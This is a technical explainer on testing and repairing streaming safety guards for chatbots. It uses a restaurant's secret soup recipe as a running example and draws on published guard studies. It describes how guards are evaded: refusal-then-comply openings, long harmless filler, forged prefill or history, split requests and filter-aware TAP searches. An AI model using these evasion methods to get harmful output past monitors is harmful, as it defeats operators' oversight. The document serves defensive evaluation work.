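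The paper measures all these positions from the start of the reply. The average harmful reply in its dataset, FineHarm, has about 416 words, so 10% of that is about 42 words. A stop at word 42 would be slow if the harm began at word 0, fast if it began at word 35, and premature if it began at word 200.

We can estimate from FineHarm's composition how well SCM could have scored by judging the request alone. Only 160 of the dataset's 12,837 harmful replies answer harmless requests, so a guard that flagged every reply to a harmful request would catch 98.8% of the harmful replies. It would also flag 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless replies, giving it a macro F1 of about 78.

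SCM's 97.45 is well above that, so it must have learned something from the replies, but it may have learned to recognize refusals rather than harm. Many of the harmless replies to harmful requests are presumably refusals, and a refusal is usually clear within a few words. A guard could gain most of those 19 points by checking whether the reply opens with an apology. That check couldn't distinguish a leak from a harmless answer when both open with advice about washing your hands.

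The paper offers some evidence against a bias towards early text. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the replies in FineHarm, so SCM is unlikely to have learned to favour one position. But the spread of all harmful words doesn't show where the first one is. A reply that lists ingredients from beginning to end has an even spread and an onset at 0. In FineHarm's harmful replies, 46% of sentences are harmful, and a typical reply has about 21 sentences. If the harmful sentences were placed at random, 84% of replies would have at least one in their first three sentences.

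The word labels are rough as well. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers then marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. In a sentence that reveals the soup recipe, "bowl" and "stir" would be marked harmful along with "celeriac". The researchers preferred this method to two others because a small SCM trained on the labels scored best, at 97.91 against 92.76 and 89.92. But those scores measure whether the SCM classified whole replies correctly, which it could do even if trained on badly placed labels. The SingProbe team inspected FineHarm by hand and found substantial noise.

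A high score on whole replies is weak evidence of good timing. Li and colleagues trained Kelp on FineHarm without word labels, and it scored 98.15, slightly above SCM. The SingProbe team later compared their own guard with a reproduction of Kelp on a test set with marked onsets. The reproduction was marginally better at telling unsafe replies from safe ones (AUC 0.994 against 0.992) but clearly worse at telling harmful tokens from safe ones (0.909 against 0.960).

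*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on SCM's timing. People marked the harmful tokens in 300 replies, and the paper compared the position of the first harmful token with the position where each guard stepped in. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream both intervened near the start much more often than the harm began there, so some of their alarms must have come before any harmful text. SCM's 18% may be partly due to these early alarms.

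Fang and colleagues' comparison is limited because they chose replies in which the harm was easy to locate, and they were promoting a rival guard. They also compared overall distributions instead of measuring the gap between the start of the harm and the alarm in each reply. If the harm starts 20% of the way through one reply and 80% of the way through another, a guard that stops them at 80% and 20% matches the distribution exactly but is wrong about both. The researchers attribute the early alarms to isolated keywords, but a guard that reacted to the request would produce the same pattern. Pairs of replies to the same request would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

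SCM may be able to detect harm that starts late in a reply. The paper gives an example in which a reply condemns poaching and then offers a guide to it, and SCM reacts to the "However" between the two. One example doesn't show how often this works, and many harmless replies also contain "However". To find out what SCM does when a harmful recipe starts at token 300, someone would have to test it on such replies and on safe ones that begin the same way.

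### Building a test set with late recipes

SingStreamBench, the SingProbe team's test set, is a useful example to follow. It includes safe refusals of unsafe requests, harmless openings that continue safely, and unsafe replies that open with background information or a disclaimer. Some of its requests contain several questions, only one of them unsafe. The larger version has 2,428 samples, and people checked all 210 in the smaller one. The restaurant needs a simpler test set built around its own rule and check.

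1. **Define the onset.** It could be the first word that reveals an ingredient, quantity or step specific to the house recipe. Record the start of that sentence too, because many published onsets use it.
2. **Choose about 50 requests.** Some should ask for the recipe outright, some should lead to it innocently, and some should bury it among questions about opening hours. Every request gets both a safe and an unsafe reply, so the request can't give away the answer.
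3. **Write about 400 tokens of harmless kitchen advice for each request.** Both replies use the same advice, word for word.
4. **Write two passages of similar length and vocabulary.** One gives the recipe. The other might describe how the soup tastes and which vegetables are in season.
5. **Insert each passage at several depths with a program.** Depths of 0, 20, 80, 200 and 400 tokens would do, moved to the nearest sentence break. The rest of the advice follows the passage, so the reply's length stays the same and only the position changes.
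6. **Have two people confirm the onsets.** They should read each reply one sentence at a time and stop when the text so far breaks the rule. Set aside any pair on which they disagree.
7. **Freeze the set before anyone adjusts the check.** Keep it out of the training data, along with anything else made by the same process.

The same person or model should write both passages in step 4. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues trained a guard on pairs whose safe and unsafe replies came from different models. The share of matched pairs that the guard got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to tell the two models' writing apart.

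For the same reason, the program has to insert the safe passage the same way it inserts the recipe. If only the unsafe replies changed subject abruptly, the check could identify them by that change alone.

The sentence-by-sentence reading in step 6 follows SingStreamBench, which labels the reply so far rather than each sentence alone. A reader can't tell whether "Use twice as much of it as of the onion" is harmful without knowing what "it" is.

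The depths should suit the check. If the check last runs at token 100, the restaurant should add onsets at tokens 85 and 110, just inside and just outside its reach. Fifty requests at five depths make 250 pairs, or 500 replies. With 50 pairs at each depth, a score of 80% correct has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a window that ends too soon, but not a small decline in accuracy.

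For each depth, the restaurant should report the four pair outcomes, the early alarms, the median delay, the misses and the number of recipe tokens shown. A single average over all depths would depend mostly on which depths the restaurant chose. The pattern across depths also helps identify the cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both replies at every depth | The request or the shared advice triggers the check | Replace the request with a neutral one, then replace the advice |
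| Flags both replies only when the passage comes late | Something in the advice triggers the check before the passage begins | Find the sentence at which the alarm sounds |
| Flags the recipe up to a certain depth and nothing beyond it | The window ends there | Log the text that reaches the check |
| Misses more recipes as depth increases, without a sharp break | The text before the recipe weakens the verdict | Use different advice of the same length |
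| Flags only the safe reply in some pairs | A word in the safe passage triggers the check, or someone swapped the labels | Read those pairs |

Replacing the request works in the soup example because the recipe is secret whatever the customer asked. It doesn't work when the request helps show what the reply means, as with the chemicals disguised as food flavourings in Anthropic's tests. After a neutral request, the same words might really be about food, so a check that changed its verdict could be right.

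## Repairing a check that a harmless opening misleads

Lenin and colleagues report that a harmful reply could get past an earlier version of HaloGuard if it began with a single refusal sentence, or if the harmful part came after a long stretch of harmless text. They added training examples that refuse first and then comply to counter the refusal trick, and changed which parts of a reply the guard scores to counter the long filler. They don't report how often either trick works on the released version, so anyone who adopts the guard should still run the paired test on it.

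The restaurant should likewise choose a repair that fits what its own tests found.

| What the tests found | Repair |
|---|---|
| The recipe never reached the check | Add windows or shorten the replies |
| The recipe got high scores, but the reply passed | Change the rule that turns scores into a verdict |
| An added sentence lowered the recipe's scores | Change the grading prompt or retrain the guard |
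| The guard gave both replies in a pair the same verdict | Retrain it on matched pairs |
| The guard flagged the recipe after the customer had seen it | Hold text back until the guard has read it |

### Reading the whole reply

The restaurant can fix many coverage failures by changing a setting so that the check runs until the reply ends instead of stopping at token 50. Replies that exceed the guard's length limit take more work. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, including the policy text and the request. When a reply is too long, they score two windows, one from the start of the reply and one from the end. Where the windows overlap, they give each token the higher of its two scores. Either window alone would miss a recipe at the other end of a reply padded with filler.

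If the policy and the request take up 512 tokens, each window has 1,536 tokens left for the reply, so two windows can cover a reply of up to 3,072 tokens. In a reply of 4,000 tokens, they miss tokens 1,537 to 2,464, and neither window includes a recipe in that gap. If both windows include the request, a longer request widens the gap.

Sliding windows close the gap. If the reply has *N* tokens, each window holds *W* of them and a new window starts every *s* tokens, the check needs

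⌈(N − W) / s⌉ + 1

windows, with the last one moved back so that it ends where the reply ends. For N = 4,000, W = 1,536 and s = 1,024, that makes four. Neighbouring windows share at least 512 tokens, so any recipe up to that length fits entirely into at least one of them.

Each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags 2% of safe replies on each window and the errors are independent, checking four windows raises the rate to 7.8%. The later windows also lack the beginning of the reply, so they may omit what "twice as much of it" refers to. And if the reply gives one ingredient every 600 tokens, each window may contain too little of the recipe for the guard to recognise it.

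A limit on reply length avoids all of this. A booking assistant rarely needs 1,500 tokens, and if the restaurant caps replies at that length, one window is enough.

Two-window scoring also has a problem when the customer sees the text as the model writes it, because the end of the reply doesn't exist yet. Lenin and colleagues don't explain how the second window works in that case. The restaurant could use a sliding window, scoring the most recent 1,536 tokens as the reply grows. Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, because HaloGuard took about as long to score a token after 1,024 tokens of reply (22.8 milliseconds) as after 128 (22.6).

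### Checking by token, by sentence or by forecast

A check that reads the whole reply can run at different intervals. HaloGuard 2.0 runs at every token, scoring the harm in the text so far. On one high-end graphics processor, it scored the next token of 64 replies together in 23.7 milliseconds, or 0.37 milliseconds of processor time per reply. Each reply's next score still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds to arrive, so a model that writes more than about 42 tokens per second gets ahead of the guard unless the guard scores several tokens at once. Lenin and colleagues expect that an optimisation they didn't use would make the guard considerably faster on a single reply.

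*SentGuard* runs its check after each sentence and shows the user only text that has passed.

1. The model writes a sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. The guard reads the request and everything written so far, while the model writes the next sentence.
3. If the text passes, the user sees the sentence. If it doesn't, the system can stop the reply, and the user never sees the sentence that caused the alarm.

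The researchers estimated the added delay by replaying recorded replies, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces. One check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the reply would finish 576 milliseconds late. If the model kept writing during the checks, the reply would finish only 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because the guard would finish each check before the model finished the next sentence. At 320 tokens per second, the guard could not keep up, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

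These figures measure when the reply finishes. The customer also has to wait for the first sentence to be complete, which takes half a second for ten tokens at 20 tokens per second. The system uses punctuation to find where sentences end, so an unpunctuated list of ingredients could stay in the buffer for much longer.

*SentGuard* also shows why the restaurant shouldn't give unfinished replies to a guard trained on finished ones. On the paper's test set, where the text includes the model's reasoning, the whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45.39% of safe outputs at some point. The average reported for SentGuard implies a rate of about 5% on the same set. On XSTest-Response, the two guards had similar rates, 5.16% and 4.62%, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of text. HaloGuard's training data contains no reasoning, which matters if customers can open the chatbot's reasoning.

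SentGuard's training included partial replies, sampled most densely around the first harmful sentence. Including them raised the share of harmful WildGuardTest replies it caught within two sentences from 61.27% to 88.73%. It may have flagged some of those replies before they contained anything harmful.

StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates how harmful the reply is likely to become. To produce a training target for an unfinished reply, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations. A guard model then scored the 16 completed replies for harm, and the target was the average,

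v = (1/16) Σₘ hₘ,

where *hₘ* is the score of the *m*-th completed reply, from 0 to 1. If "To make this soup, you would first need" led to the recipe in 4 of the 16 continuations and to harmless text in the others, the target would be about 0.25. The continuations are needed only for training. In use, the guard reads the text so far and predicts the average directly.

The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size, missed 7.9%. But in 91% of these replies, the first sentence is already unsafe, so these results are weak evidence of how well either model would catch a harmful recipe that starts in the third paragraph.

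When the researchers used the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, the guard flagged 95.1% on time, but false alarms on XSTest-Response rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. When they used the lowest, the guard flagged only 82.5% on time, and false alarms fell slightly to 4.1%.

Forecasting has two weaknesses against misleading openings. First, the continuations came from ordinary versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which may refuse or stay harmless where a jailbroken assistant would go on to the recipe, so the forecast risk after a hygiene tip could be too low. Second, the researchers generated continuations only for unsafe requests, because all the unsafe replies in their training data answered unsafe requests. The guard is therefore not trained to forecast replies to innocent questions, such as why the soup tastes so good, and it could learn to rely on the request, as Lenin and colleagues found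 their own guard did.

| Guard | What the score estimates | When it runs | False alarms on XSTest-Response | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Harm in the text so far | Every token | 5.4% | 23.7 ms for 64 replies together |
| SentGuard | Harm in the text so far | Every sentence | 4.6% | 36 ms |
| StreamGuard 8B | Harm likely by the end | Every token | 4.5% | 2.4–9.5 ms across the guards tested |

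Each guard wrongly flagged between 17 and 20 of the 368 safe replies, so the false alarm rates are too close to rank the guards. The times were measured on different hardware and software, so they give only a rough idea of how much computation each guard needs.

Checking one sentence at a time seems to suit the restaurant best. A whole sentence usually contains enough to show whether it reveals part of the recipe, and the check runs before the customer sees any of it, even when the whole reply is as short as "The secret is celeriac."

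### Turning scores into a verdict

HaloGuard 2.0's rule flags a reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Suppose the first six tokens score 0.10, 0.20, 0.72, 0.65, 0.71 and 0.74.

| Token | Score | At least 0.975? | This token and the one before at least 0.70? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | No | No | Continue |
| 2 | 0.20 | No | No | Continue |
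| 3 | 0.72 | No | No, the one before scored 0.20 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.65 | No | No | Continue |
| 5 | 0.71 | No | No, the one before scored 0.65 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.74 | No | Yes | Unsafe |

The rule flags the reply at the sixth token, and the verdict is final. A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the reply at the third token, where the high score might have been a brief spike. The multilingual version of HaloGuard requires three tokens in a row to score 0.675 or above, so it would not yet have flagged the reply after the sixth token. This version can never flag a reply of one or two tokens.

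Rules like these also prevent a harmless opening from offsetting the recipe's high scores. For example, a reply might contain 80 tokens of hygiene advice that score 0.05 each and 40 tokens of recipe that score 0.90 each. Its average score is 0.33, so a rule that flags averages above 0.50 would pass it. HaloGuard's rule would flag the reply at the second recipe token, however long the hygiene advice was.

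But no rule can make up for low scores on the recipe itself. The guard considers all the earlier text when it scores a token, so the hygiene advice could lower the recipe's scores from 0.90 to 0.60, and the rule would never fire. To find out which problem it has, the restaurant can log the recipe tokens' scores with and without the opening. If the scores barely change but the verdict does, the problem is the rule. If the scores drop, the guard needs a better grading prompt or more training.

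Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying many combinations on the same six benchmarks they used to report results. To check how much this inflated the guard's scores, they chose thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. The average F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6, so the effect was small.

The best thresholds can change when the guard does. Before its second phase of training, HaloGuard worked best with thresholds of 0.91 for a single token and 0.86 for three in a row. The restaurant should set its thresholds again after any retraining, using replies that aren't in the final test.

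### Teaching the guard where harm begins

If an opening lowers the recipe's scores, an easy first attempt is a content-only grading prompt like the one that helped GPT-4o-mini. Some guards don't accept such instructions, and the opening may still mislead others. In either case, the remaining option is to retrain the guard or ask the vendor to do so.

Lenin and colleagues train HaloGuard with a label for every token. In an unsafe reply, tokens count as safe until the harmful content begins and as unsafe from there on. If the assistant apologises and then gives the recipe, the apology is labelled safe and the recipe unsafe. Training therefore penalises the guard if the apology leads it to treat the recipe as safe.

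The training process adjusts the guard to reduce the weighted average error

L = Σₜ wₜ eₜ / Σₜ wₜ,

where *eₜ* is the error at token *t*. It is −log *pₜ* if the correct label is unsafe and −log(1 − *pₜ*) if it is safe, with *pₜ* as the guard's probability of harm. The weight *wₜ* is usually 1 but rises to λ within 16 tokens of an onset that comes partway through a reply. Lenin and colleagues used λ = 5 in the first phase of training and λ = 3 in the second. In a reply of 200 tokens with its onset at 80, a λ of 3 raises the share of the total weight on the 33 tokens around the onset from 16.5% to 37%. The guard has more to gain from getting the change right.

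These labels helped little in the first phase because few of the unsafe replies had any safe text before the harm. The guard got only 13.9% of matched pairs right. For the second phase, the researchers built a new set of 106,043 replies around the guard's mistakes.

1. They collected errors from their development data and from the six benchmarks.
2. They compared each error with their policy and removed the cases where the benchmark's label was wrong or its policy differed from theirs. In a review of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, only 66.6% were real mistakes by the guard.
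3. They sorted the real mistakes into types, such as alarms caused by the request, innocent uses of alarming words, refusals followed by compliance, and very short replies.
4. They turned each type into examples from which a language model generated many new replies.
5. They gave every safe reply an unsafe twin that answers the same request in similar words and at similar length. The same model wrote both twins, to keep their style alike.
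6. A separate judge confirmed both labels before a pair entered the set.

About half of the unsafe replies (51.2%) start with safe text such as a caveat, a refusal or an overview. The model generated the safe and harmful parts separately, so the researchers knew exactly where the harmful text began.

An earlier experiment shows why the twins matter. The researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but the guard's recall (the share of unsafe replies it catches) fell by 17 percentage points. They concluded that the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. A restaurant that adds hundreds of harmless kitchen tips to the training data to reduce false alarms risks the same result, unless it also adds leaks that contain similar tips.

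### What the second phase gained and lost

After training a copy of the first guard on the new replies, Lenin and colleagues averaged the two models. A guard consists of hundreds of millions of numbers, called weights, and the released version uses the mean of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_released = ½ θ_base + ½ θ_corrective.

Averaging the two models worked better than using either alone. In one early round, the base guard had a mean F1 of 72.8, the corrective model 69.1, and a guard trained from scratch on both sets of data 70.7. The researchers found that the corrective model had learned to read the reply, but its scores were closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe replies as well as before. Averaging restored the spread of scores and kept much of the correction.

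The released guard raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and reduced the number of false positives from 1,465 to 912. Pooled over all the benchmarks, the false negative rate fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. On WildGuardTest, F1 rose by 13 points and the false positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the guard missed slightly more harmful replies, with the false negative rate rising from 28.7% to 30.1%. F1 alone would therefore mislead a restaurant that mainly wants to stop leaks.

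The benchmark results probably overstate how well the guard does on new material, because Lenin and colleagues chose what to teach in the second phase partly from the guard's errors on those benchmarks. They kept the benchmark replies and near-copies of them out of the training data, which rules out simple memorisation, but the guard still had the advantage of training on the same types of mistake. The test on held-out halves corrects only for the choice of thresholds.

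Averaging also made the guard worse at handling misleading openings. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues mixed a base model and a corrective model in several proportions.

| Model | Onset recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

The paper doesn't define onset recall, but it presumably measures how often the guard catches a reply that turns harmful partway through. If so, the equal-mix model would miss 524 of 1,000 such replies and the corrective model would miss 274. The corrective model's F1 is 76.3 here but 69.1 in the other comparison, so the two results must come from different rounds or decision rules.

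The equal mix is the better choice for general traffic that resembles the benchmarks. If customers deliberately bury the recipe, a mix closer to the corrective model may be better despite its extra errors. The restaurant could train the two models once and test several mixes on its own matched pairs, since averaging takes no further training. The second phase took 62 minutes on two processors, so building the data will probably take more work.

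### Training for the same verdict on different wording

A guard can also learn to give consistent verdicts without anyone labelling new replies. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six guard models to give the same score to different wordings of a reply. One guard had given safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41 to two ordinary refusals that meant much the same thing.

For each reply, a small language model wrote several paraphrases and then removed those it judged to have a different meaning. The guard scored the remaining versions, and Pinneri and Louizos combined the scores into one target, *p̂*. They then trained the guard to reduce its average distance from that target,

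L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where *pᵢ* is the safety score of version *i*.

The choice of training target turned out to matter. Suppose a leaked recipe comes in five wordings, with safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The guard flags scores below 0.50, so it would flag the first three and pass the other two. The mean is 0.55, so using it as the target would train the guard to pass all five. The median, 0.40, is better because it falls below the threshold, but it is still close.

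Pinneri and Louizos use a target that depends on how the scores are spread. They convert each score to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and use the quartiles *Q₁*, *Q₂* and *Q₃* to measure the skew:

(Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

In the example this gives 0.71, which means a few wordings look much safer than the rest. The method's target is then the 25th percentile, which is 0.30 here. The target is the 75th percentile if a few wordings look much less safe than the rest, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

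The mean and median targets both made the guards less accurate on BeaverTails, a public benchmark. The mean target made verdicts more consistent partly by shifting the guards towards labelling everything safe. The skew-based target reduced flips and improved accuracy for five of the six guards.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
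| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

The flip rates are not comparable with those from the wrapper tests. Pinneri and Louizos count a reply as flipped if even one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict. They also average three groups of replies (confidently safe, confidently unsafe and in between) with equal weight, regardless of group size.

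The next test used styles that were not in the guards' training, including legal language and pirate talk. Among replies that a guard had confidently classified as unsafe, flips became rarer for all six models, falling from 58.33% to 37.04% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Among replies confidently classified as safe, flips became more common for three of the six, rising from 18.90% to 26.85% for Granite Guardian 8B. On this evidence, the training would help more against disguised leaks than against false alarms.

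The method sets its target from the guard's own scores, so it can make a guard consistently wrong, which matters for leaks. If the five wordings of the recipe had scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the two low scores would count as outliers and the target would be 0.70. Training would then teach the guard to pass the two versions it had correctly flagged.

The restaurant can avoid this because it already has labelled leaks. It can train the guard to classify each leak as unsafe both with and without the wrappers. It should add the same wrappers to safe replies, or the guard may learn to treat a hygiene tip as a sign of a leak. Wrappers are safer than paraphrases because the model that filtered the paraphrases was fairly unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had closely matching meanings, though a much stricter confidence setting raised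 that to 92%.

Pinneri and Louizos studied natural rewording, not deliberate attacks or added sentences, so we still don't know whether their training keeps an opening apology from misleading a guard.

They also report that temperature scaling, which divides a guard's log-odds by a constant, reduced flips in some groups. For one ShieldGemma model, flips among the in-between replies dropped from 50% to 3%. This wouldn't repair the restaurant's check, because dividing by a positive constant can't move a score across 0.50, so every verdict stays the same. The flip rate in a group can change only because replies move between groups.

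### Holding back text until the check has read it

Even a well-trained guard needs to read part of a harmful answer before it can recognise it. Lenin and colleagues point out that the model has already produced those tokens by the time the guard reacts. Where no leak is acceptable, they recommend a short buffer, in which the application holds back each token until the model has written a set number of further tokens and the guard has scored them.

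Let *d* be the number of recipe tokens the guard needs, *v* the model's speed in tokens per second, *ℓ* the time one check takes in seconds and *B* the number of tokens held back. The customer sees about

max(0, d + vℓ − B)

tokens of the recipe. With d = 12, v = 80 and ℓ = 0.036, the model has written about 15 recipe tokens when the alarm comes, so a buffer of 15 hides them all. At that speed, the text reaches the customer about a fifth of a second later than it otherwise would.

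The restaurant shouldn't base the buffer on the guard's median delay, because half of the leaks that the guard catches take at least that long. If 95% of the alarms come within 40 recipe tokens, a buffer of about 43 would hide the recipe completely in those cases. At the end of the reply, the buffer also has to hold its tokens until the guard has scored the last one. Otherwise, a short list of ingredients could fit into the buffer and reach the user unchecked.

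Once the guard flags a reply, the application should discard the buffered text. A buffer, however long, does not stop leaks that the guard misses.

### Controlling who writes the opening

The restaurant can also make misleading openings harder to produce. Some model providers allow prefill, in which the calling program writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, forcing a format such as JSON and keeping the model in character. An attacker who can use prefill has the same control over the opening that Qi and colleagues had when they supplied the start of a harmful answer.

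Anthropic withdrew prefill with its Claude 4.6 models, so a request that ends with text written on the assistant's behalf now returns an error. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a forum post about the Databricks platform, the user cormierjohn quotes Claude Opus 4.7's error message that the conversation must end with a user message. The message gives no reason for the change, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic removed prefill for safety. Programs that used prefill to set the output format can use structured outputs or instructions instead.

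The restaurant's customers can use prefill only if its website lets them. If the browser sends the whole conversation and the restaurant's server passes it on unchanged, a customer can add text in the assistant's name. The server should accept only the customer's new message and build the rest of the conversation from its own records. This is especially important with models that still allow prefill, including open models that the restaurant runs itself.

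The same precaution covers earlier turns, because a customer who can edit the record could make it look as if the assistant had already agreed to share the recipe. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a partial safeguard in Claude Fable 5.2. The model returns an error if a program changes an earlier message, the tools or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn. A false history without such a block would apparently not trigger the error, so the server still needs its own record.

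If the restaurant's own software writes the opening, such as a standard greeting, the check should receive the opening and the model's text together, exactly as the customer will see them.

A customer can still ask the model for a particular opening, as Wei and colleagues did. Control over the conversation makes the model less likely to write the recipe, but the check still has to catch the recipe when the model writes it.

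## Testing the whole system and deciding whether it is good enough

The soup recipe reaches a customer only if the request passes the input check, the model writes the recipe, and the reply passes the output check. A weakness in one check may therefore not weaken the whole system. A hygiene tip might make the output check miss a fifth of leaks, but if the input check blocks every request that demands such a tip, no recipes leak this way. But when an innocent question leads the model to give the recipe, only the output check can stop the leak.

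The probability that an attempt succeeds is

P(leak) = P(request passes) × P(model writes the recipe | request passes) × P(reply passes | both of these),

where the upright bar means "given that". It is tempting to test each stage separately and multiply the results, but that works only if the stages fail independently.

Suppose the restaurant's testers make 1,000 attempts to get the recipe, 800 of them blunt and 200 disguised. Each stage lets through 10% of the blunt attempts and 60% of the disguised ones, or 20% overall.

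| Stage | Let through, tested on all attempts | Let through, of the attempts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | 20% | 20% |
| Model | 20% | 40% |
| Output check | 20% | 55% |
| Product | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Multiplying the separate rates predicts 8 leaks, but the system produces 44. The earlier stages remove most of the blunt attempts, so nine in ten of the attempts that reach the output check are disguised. The restaurant has to send complete attempts through the whole system and log what each stage did so that it can trace the leaks.

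### Published attacks on complete systems

Xin and colleagues tested jailbreaks against models with filters on both the request and the reply. Their December 2025 preprint and 2026 conference paper report the same study, so they count as one piece of evidence. They merged five public collections into 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They ran ten attack methods against seven models and six filters, though not in every combination.

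The table shows one attack, TAP, which uses a language model to search for a wording that works. Without a filter, TAP succeeded on 88% of the harmful requests against the small open model Vicuna-7B. The last two columns come from a separate test on requests with no jailbreak.

| Filter | TAP attempts that passed | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 34% | 77% | 5% |
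| Llama Guard | 10% | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 58% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe (requests only) | 14% | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 1% | 99% | 14% |

Prompt Guard stopped every attempt, but it also flagged every harmless request. The harmless requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so most of these filters would probably raise fewer false alarms about table bookings. o3 missed almost no attempts and flagged about one harmless request in seven. It took 7.22 seconds per sample according to the paper's table. The text gives the figure in milliseconds, but seconds seem more plausible for a reasoning model.

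The results also show that the request and reply checks tended to miss the same attempts. Against the ReNeLLM attack on Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard flagged 81% of the requests and 85% of the replies. If its misses had been independent, 2.9% of attempts would have passed both checks, but 9% did. The same guard model ran both checks, so shared blind spots are a likely reason.

They may not be the whole reason, because the pass rate counts every attempt that neither filter flagged, including those the model refused. With another attack on the same model, 35% of attempts passed Llama Guard, though only 17% succeeded with no filter, so at least half of those passes were harmless. A few of the published rates are also arithmetically impossible, which makes the general pattern more trustworthy than any single figure. In one row, a filter flags 92% of the requests and still lets 21% of attempts through.

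Attackers who take the filter into account do much better. In a small follow-up, Xin and colleagues changed TAP to keep searching until the reply also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The average number of search rounds rose from 2.03 to 3.42, which is little extra work for an attacker with an automated tool.

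The study doesn't test misleading openings, because the researchers never varied the first sentence of a harmful reply while keeping the rest fixed. The restaurant still needs the paired test for that.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more about a complete system than most developers have. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it for two classifiers. One screened the request, and the other scored the reply at every token and could stop it.

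They also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks that the input classifier had let through. The restaurant needs this kind of conditional rate for its own output check. The table does not rank the layers by effectiveness, because any attack that two layers could have stopped counts toward the one added earlier.

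This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would be far too many refusals for a product. A later version, trained on a different constitution about chemical weapons, added far fewer refusals, and its figure is the one Anthropic usually quotes.

One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a field. In fact, a programming error had let the tester receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. In the restaurant example, 128 tokens is enough for the whole list of ingredients. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success, because the classifier did flag the reply.

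*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Attackers had got past the first version by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by using code words such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals. The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request first and then keeps scoring the reply in light of that request.

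The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older pair because a larger model now processed the replies. In two further steps, the researchers reduced computation to below the older pair's level.

### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, because the user notices nothing unless the stronger classifier agrees. The average cost is

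cost = cost₁ + f × cost₂,

where *f* is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' system, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. That gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the strong classifier on everything.

A cascade blocks a leak only if both stages flag it, so a leak needs to get past only one stage, rather than both as it would if either check could block a reply. Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of recipes and the stronger second stage catches 90% of those, for a total of 85.5%. If adding a hygiene tip lowers the escalation rate to 60%, the cascade can't catch more than 60% of the recipes, even with a perfect second stage. The restaurant should therefore run the paired test on the first stage separately, counting a flip whenever the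 added sentence prevents escalation.

### Reading the model's internal activity

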